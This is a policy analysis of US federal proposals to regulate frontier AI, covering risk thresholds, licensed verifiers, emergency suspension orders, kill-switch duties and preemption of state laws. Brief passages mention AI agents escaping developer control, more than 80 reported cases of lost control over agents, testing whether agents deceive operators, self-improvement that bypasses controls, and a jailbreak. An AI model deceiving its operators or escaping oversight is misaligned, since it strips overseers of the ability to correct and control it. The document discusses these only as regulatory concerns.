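None of the main proposals in Congress sets a numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be. Several would move that decision from the developer to a federal official, a licensed outside body or a judge. Most would also override at least part of the state laws.

These proposals range from full bills to a list of principles. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (S. 2938) have full legislative text. Senator Maria Cantwell has published six principles but no text. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a draft known publicly only from press reports. Anthropic wrote its own bill and was circulating it on Capitol Hill when Politico published it in October.

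| Proposal | Coverage | Quantity | Procedure | Limit | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations, plus money tests for heavier duties | Expected benefits against catastrophic risk | Each licensed verifier's own, approved by the Commerce Department | Benefits must outweigh the risk | Emergency order, but only if the risk is imminent |
| Hawley-Blumenthal (bill) | 10²⁶ operations | Likelihood of incidents such as loss of control | Energy Department's tests | None | Daily fines for releasing a model without taking part |
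| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar (press reports) | The most advanced models | Not public | In dispute | "Unsafe", with no public definition | Government could block release |
| Cantwell (principles) | Frontier models | For NIST to decide | Continuous testing by government and outsiders | For NIST to decide | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked) | Frontier developers | Size and imminence of a possible disaster | Registered evaluators check the models | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | A court could block the model |

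### The FRONTIER Act's limit

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. Trahan revised it in November, so some of the July provisions may since have changed. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

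| Tier | Test | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

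The spending test would close a gap in the state laws. A laboratory with $400 million in yearly sales and $3 billion in yearly spending is not a large frontier developer under California law, but it would be one under the bill. A laboratory with nothing to sell would still avoid the heavier duties, no matter how much it spent.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If an efficient model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary would have no power to add it, even though the official is supposed to cover the developers that present catastrophic risk.

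The bill does define how much risk is acceptable, which no state law does. Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the catastrophe in question would cost $500 billion. One expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in 10:

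1/100 × $500 billion = $5 billion, so the model passes

1/10 × $500 billion = $50 billion, so the model fails

The cutoff is a 4% chance, but nobody can currently estimate such a probability well enough to tell whether a model is above or below it. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, over what period, or how to weigh lives against money. Doubling a model's benefits would double the risk it is allowed to pose. The nuclear regulator's safety goals, by contrast, give people living near a plant the same protection however much electricity it sells.

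### Who would apply it

A licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer meets this standard. To get a license, the verifier would submit a plan with its benchmarks, metrics and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate and the verifier independent of the AI industry. Because each verifier would write its own test, a developer could hire the one whose test looked easiest.

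The risk of losing their license gives verifiers a reason to resist this. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if a model it had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. But people harmed by a catastrophe could almost never sue the verifier, because they would have to prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

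After each assessment, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the verifier's recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of the assessment, the developer would report to the Under Secretary and publish a summary with a redacted copy.

The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to fix anything. Its list of punishable violations includes failing to hire a verifier, refusing access, and missing the deadline for a response, but not ignoring the advice. Commerce would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might close the gap. Otherwise, unless the risk was imminent, a developer could fail the assessment, accurately report that it planned to do nothing, and release the model.

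The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and this power could matter more than the definition of acceptable risk. For example, the rules might require every framework to state its hacking threshold as a score on a named test. However, developers would still identify their own thresholds, and the sponsors call the rulemaking power "narrow" in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules and take public comments, which is fast for rules this technical.

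Several of the bill's other duties are stricter than those in state laws. Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued, which settles how to count violations, a question the state laws leave open. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports could also ask a court to order compliance. But the bill's ban on false statements is weaker than California's, because it would cover only what a developer knowingly writes in a transparency report, while California's covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk more generally.

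The bill would also widen the definition of catastrophic risk to include help with a "cyber weapon." A criminal's use of a model to attack a power grid would no longer be excluded just because the criminal supervised each step.

Incident reporting would change the most. A developer would have 72 hours to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Under this rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. It might also have had to report the more than 80 cases in which it told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents, if they involved frontier models. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so companies could disagree about what counts.

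### What would stop a release, and what could a judge review?

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", with no probability or date. The process would have up to four steps:

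1. Provisional order: The Secretary makes a preliminary determination, and the order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides there is no time.
2. Hearing: The developer has 10 days to ask for one. Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request, share the information it relied on, and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
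3. Final order: The Secretary makes a written finding. The order lasts up to 90 days, and renewing it takes a new finding.
4. Court review: A federal court in Washington, D.C., can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful.

Under this kind of review, a judge mainly asks whether the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, and would not decide afresh whether the model was dangerous. A published test would give the judge something firmer to compare the explanation with, but the bill doesn't require Commerce to publish one. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if Commerce had already published methods for it, so Commerce would have more freedom if it published none.

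A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and courts could review it only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed. The June export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown could begin and end without a judge examining the evidence. Commerce would not have to publish the order. Under these rules, however, Anthropic would have received a stated reason, the conditions for lifting the order and a chance at a hearing, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

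The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This responds directly to the June export controls, which reportedly concerned a jailbreak that helped to find minor software flaws. But officials could avoid this limit by describing a similar problem as an ordinary security risk and using export controls again.

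Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years. These are serious penalties for breaking an order that rests largely on one official's judgment. Unlike any state penalty, they would be hard for the largest developers to ignore.

### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, reach California's thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

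Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would therefore stay off the market while the developer argued in court that the Secretary had been unreasonable, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would normally stay available while the government tried to prove the danger to a judge. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, so the delay might be short, but the government would need good evidence ready, and it may not have any for a new kind of danger.

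Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a judge involved, because the June export controls had led it to shut off its two best models for all users and the government never published its evidence. But a high burden of proof also benefits a company that expects to be the defendant.

Evaluators would only need to register with Commerce. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank on AI law, warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Stanciuc reports that Anthropic called the bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

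### The Senate proposals

The Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The article relays a Reuters report based on unnamed Senate aides and others close to the talks. A company could challenge a block in federal court, but the reports don't describe how closely the court would examine the decision. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

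They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz has called for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). For measurement, this question matters more than the duty of care, because companies can learn very little from a duty to pursue a goal until someone decides which test results count against them.

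Cantwell is not part of those talks. Under her principles, NIST would write the standards for frontier models and update them as risks change. Government and outside testers would test models continuously, and auditors would check compliance. Models that have dangerous abilities, or can improve themselves in ways that might bypass controls, would get closer review. A committee aide told Roll Call that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. States can't easily do the weapons tests because much of the knowledge they require is classified.

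This proposal is the most likely to produce a common test, because a single agency that already specializes in measurement, NIST, would write the standards. It is also the least finished. The aide said lawmakers hadn't decided on enforcement, which could include civil or criminal penalties. The principles don't set a test result that would stop a release, and Cantwell would have to decide whether NIST should set one. NIST has mostly written voluntary guidance, so it would need new powers and probably a different kind of staff.

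Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in testing run by the Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers who released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't set a minimum test result, so a developer could take part, get an alarming result, and release the model anyway. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress.

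Testing first and setting limits later is sensible as long as the gap between them is short. In September 2026 the two senators pressed for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Two other bills have narrower aims. S. 3952, from Senator Todd Young and co-sponsor Cantwell, would give NIST's AI testing center a permanent basis in law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

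Companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for not having a kill switch and up to $20 million for ignoring a shutdown order, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. A shutdown requirement is easier to measure than most other requirements, since an official could order a drill and time it. CISA would need to set a maximum shutdown time and specify whether the requirement covers copies running on customers' machines.

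### What the December 2025 order can do to state laws

Executive Order 14365 directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal rules displace it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from some of those states.

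A leaked draft of the order singled out California's SB 53 as "complex and burdensome" and based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The signed order instead used a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination as its example.

The order cannot void any of these laws. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, but a president's policy preference isn't law in that sense. The task force has to sue and convince a judge. Neither the task force nor any developer is publicly known to have sued over the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois.

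The argument about interstate commerce would be difficult to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, though farmers in other states raise almost all the pork sold there. The court would not strike down a law just for affecting business in other states if the law didn't favor the state's own companies. SB 53 treats developers in California and Texas alike, and most of the companies it burdens are Californian.

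Free speech is probably a better argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech. The court thought the requirement probably forced them to give opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could say the same about having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California would answer that a safety framework describes a company's own product and procedures, and that courts usually allow states to require such factual disclosures.

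In one such case, xAI sued California at the end of 2025 over AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets. AB 2013 is not a frontier safety law, but a ruling on forced disclosure could affect SB 53.

### Would federal law be a minimum or a maximum?

Congress can displace state law far more reliably than the president can. It can write a clause that lists what states may no longer regulate. Even without such a clause, a federal law overrides a state law if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

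Suppose a federal law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and a state requires reports within 24. If the federal law is a floor, or minimum, the state can keep its rule, and a developer that reports within 24 hours satisfies both. If the federal law is a ceiling, the state can't require faster reporting.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would set a federal minimum that states could exceed, because it has no clause displacing state law. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September also wants a federal minimum. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from exceeding federal requirements on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Anthropic's draft would displace state laws on much the same subjects. The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, but the details are not yet public.

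Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but the July text is less clear about whether it covers existing laws. States could not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those three areas. California could argue that its obligations, in force since January 2026, are not new. A developer would reply that "enforce" makes little sense unless the clause covers existing laws. The sponsors' summary supports the developer, but judges give more weight to the text. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new".

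The bill also gives no separate start date for preemption, so preemption would take effect the day the bill became law. Safety frameworks and audits would not be due until a year later, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. In the meantime, California could not enforce its own rules on these subjects, with no federal rules in their place. A sentence keeping the state duties in force until the federal ones began would solve this problem.

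The clause also leaves out the strictest kind of law, limits on which models a company may release. It covers only disclosure, audits and reports. A state could therefore arguably still pass a release ban like the one New York removed, or set a maximum score on a hacking test. Developers would say that such a law obstructs the federal scheme, and the state would struggle to enforce it without the power to require test results. Still, leaving room for different state bans would be odd, because the bill is meant to spare companies from different state paperwork requirements.

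Generally applicable laws would survive, so California could continue its lawsuit against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they aren't on the list, but the bill would add none. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that anyone could report an incident to the Under Secretary, but nothing in the bill would protect an employee who did so from being fired. The essay also calls it "a bold bet" to replace named state laws with a federal version that might not survive review.

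In June, the sponsors had proposed broader preemption in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also included the whistleblower protections that the July bill dropped. Trahan's office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized", but nothing in the draft distinguished this from preempting them.

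LawAI called it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill partly made both changes, but it has no three-year expiry date. A permanent ban on state laws, even a narrower one, could eventually restrict the states more than a broad temporary ban, particularly if Congress failed to update the federal rules.

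### How the states made their laws match

New York replaced most of its law with California's text in March 2026, which weakened the usual objection that state regulation will leave companies facing 50 different sets of rules. Illinois then used the same template and added a yearly audit.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that, in general, the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that follow existing industry practice became law. As a result, the state laws are fairly easy for developers to comply with and for Congress to copy, and they agree most closely on what developers were already willing to do.

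Despite the remaining differences between state laws, a company can mostly comply with all of them at once. California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York allows 72 hours, so a company that meets New York's deadline will nearly always meet California's. It can also undergo the audit Illinois requires, since no other state forbids it. Contradictory rules would be a more serious problem, for instance if New York's AI office required a company to publish test details that another state wanted kept secret, but no such conflict has happened yet.

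SB 53 also allows developers to meet its incident reporting rules by following a federal standard. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard complies with California's reporting rules as long as it meets that standard. If it fails to do so, it violates California law.

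A developer could meet California's incident-reporting duty by following federal guidance, even if that guidance is otherwise voluntary, because the developer's choice to follow it makes it enforceable. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would be an easy candidate, though the bill would displace California's reporting duty anyway. This option covers only incident reports, so a company that followed a demanding federal testing standard would still have to write a safety framework for California.

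### The argument over a patchwork

Developers and the sponsors of federal bills want one national rule. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would set a uniform standard and "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". Anthropic also said in September 2025 that it would prefer a federal law, but it endorsed SB 53 because AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its later *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to act on matters like child safety.

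Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an OpenAI proposal that the company calls "reverse federalism". Congress would first write the state laws into federal law and then displace the state versions. The plan would also make evaluation by CAISI compulsory, but the result could not block a release, so it too would require a test without setting a limit that models must meet.

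The cost of a patchwork depends on how much the rules differ and how big the company is. Suppose each distinct set of rules costs a developer $1 million a year. Fifty sets would cost $50 million, which is 10% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.25% for one with $20 billion. If the states all use one template, the cost stays close to $1 million. The patchwork argument is therefore a strong warning about future laws, though it describes the three existing laws fairly poorly.

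A better argument for federal law is that a dangerous model is a national problem, and the federal government has the classified knowledge and the specialists to test for the danger. California's emergency office has to judge incidents at companies whose models it cannot evaluate. Federal testing doesn't require preemption, though. Congress could give CAISI or the Energy Department the power to test every frontier model and still let states require more disclosure.

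Defenders of the state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling" and stop states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The July version of the FRONTIER Act arguably passes that test on incident reporting and outside assessment but fails it on false statements and the transition period.

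Preemption has also divided Republicans. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Later that year Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, despite opposition from some Republican governors, but failed.

Hashim argues in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that opponents of regulation have hurt themselves by holding out against federal laws. Each state law becomes something safety advocates can demand in return for preemption. States are already discussing accreditation for auditors, safety standards and mandatory outside evaluation of models. If they adopt these separately, their laws will diverge, which will strengthen both the case for preempting a patchwork of state laws and the advocates' bargaining position.

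### Where things stand in December 2026

Congress has passed none of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. In late September, Cruz said any committee vote on the Senate draft would have to wait for the lame duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). According to Newsquawk, which cites Punchbowl, the three negotiators were close to proposing a bill before disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold.

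Meanwhile, the White House has moved toward outside checks without a statute. Newsquawk also reports that the White House AI task force agreed in early December to set an end-of-month deadline for frontier laboratories to hire external safety auditors. Companies committed to deadlines for internal safety controls. Deadlines are easy to check, but without a law, a company that missed one would face no legal penalty. Hiring an auditor also leaves open what the auditor should measure.

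All pending bills expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress. Trahan would be in the majority, and Cantwell would be in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which would improve the chances of mandatory NIST standards. Solender reports that Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan House committee on AI.

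Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Republicans, and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax in September. His tone has softened since, but he still opposes heavy regulation. A deal would probably need some preemption to get Republican votes, and many safety groups would accept that only in exchange for much stronger federal rules.

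Unless Congress acts in the next few weeks, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins. Its members will then be deciding whether to replace laws in effect in three states, up from one.
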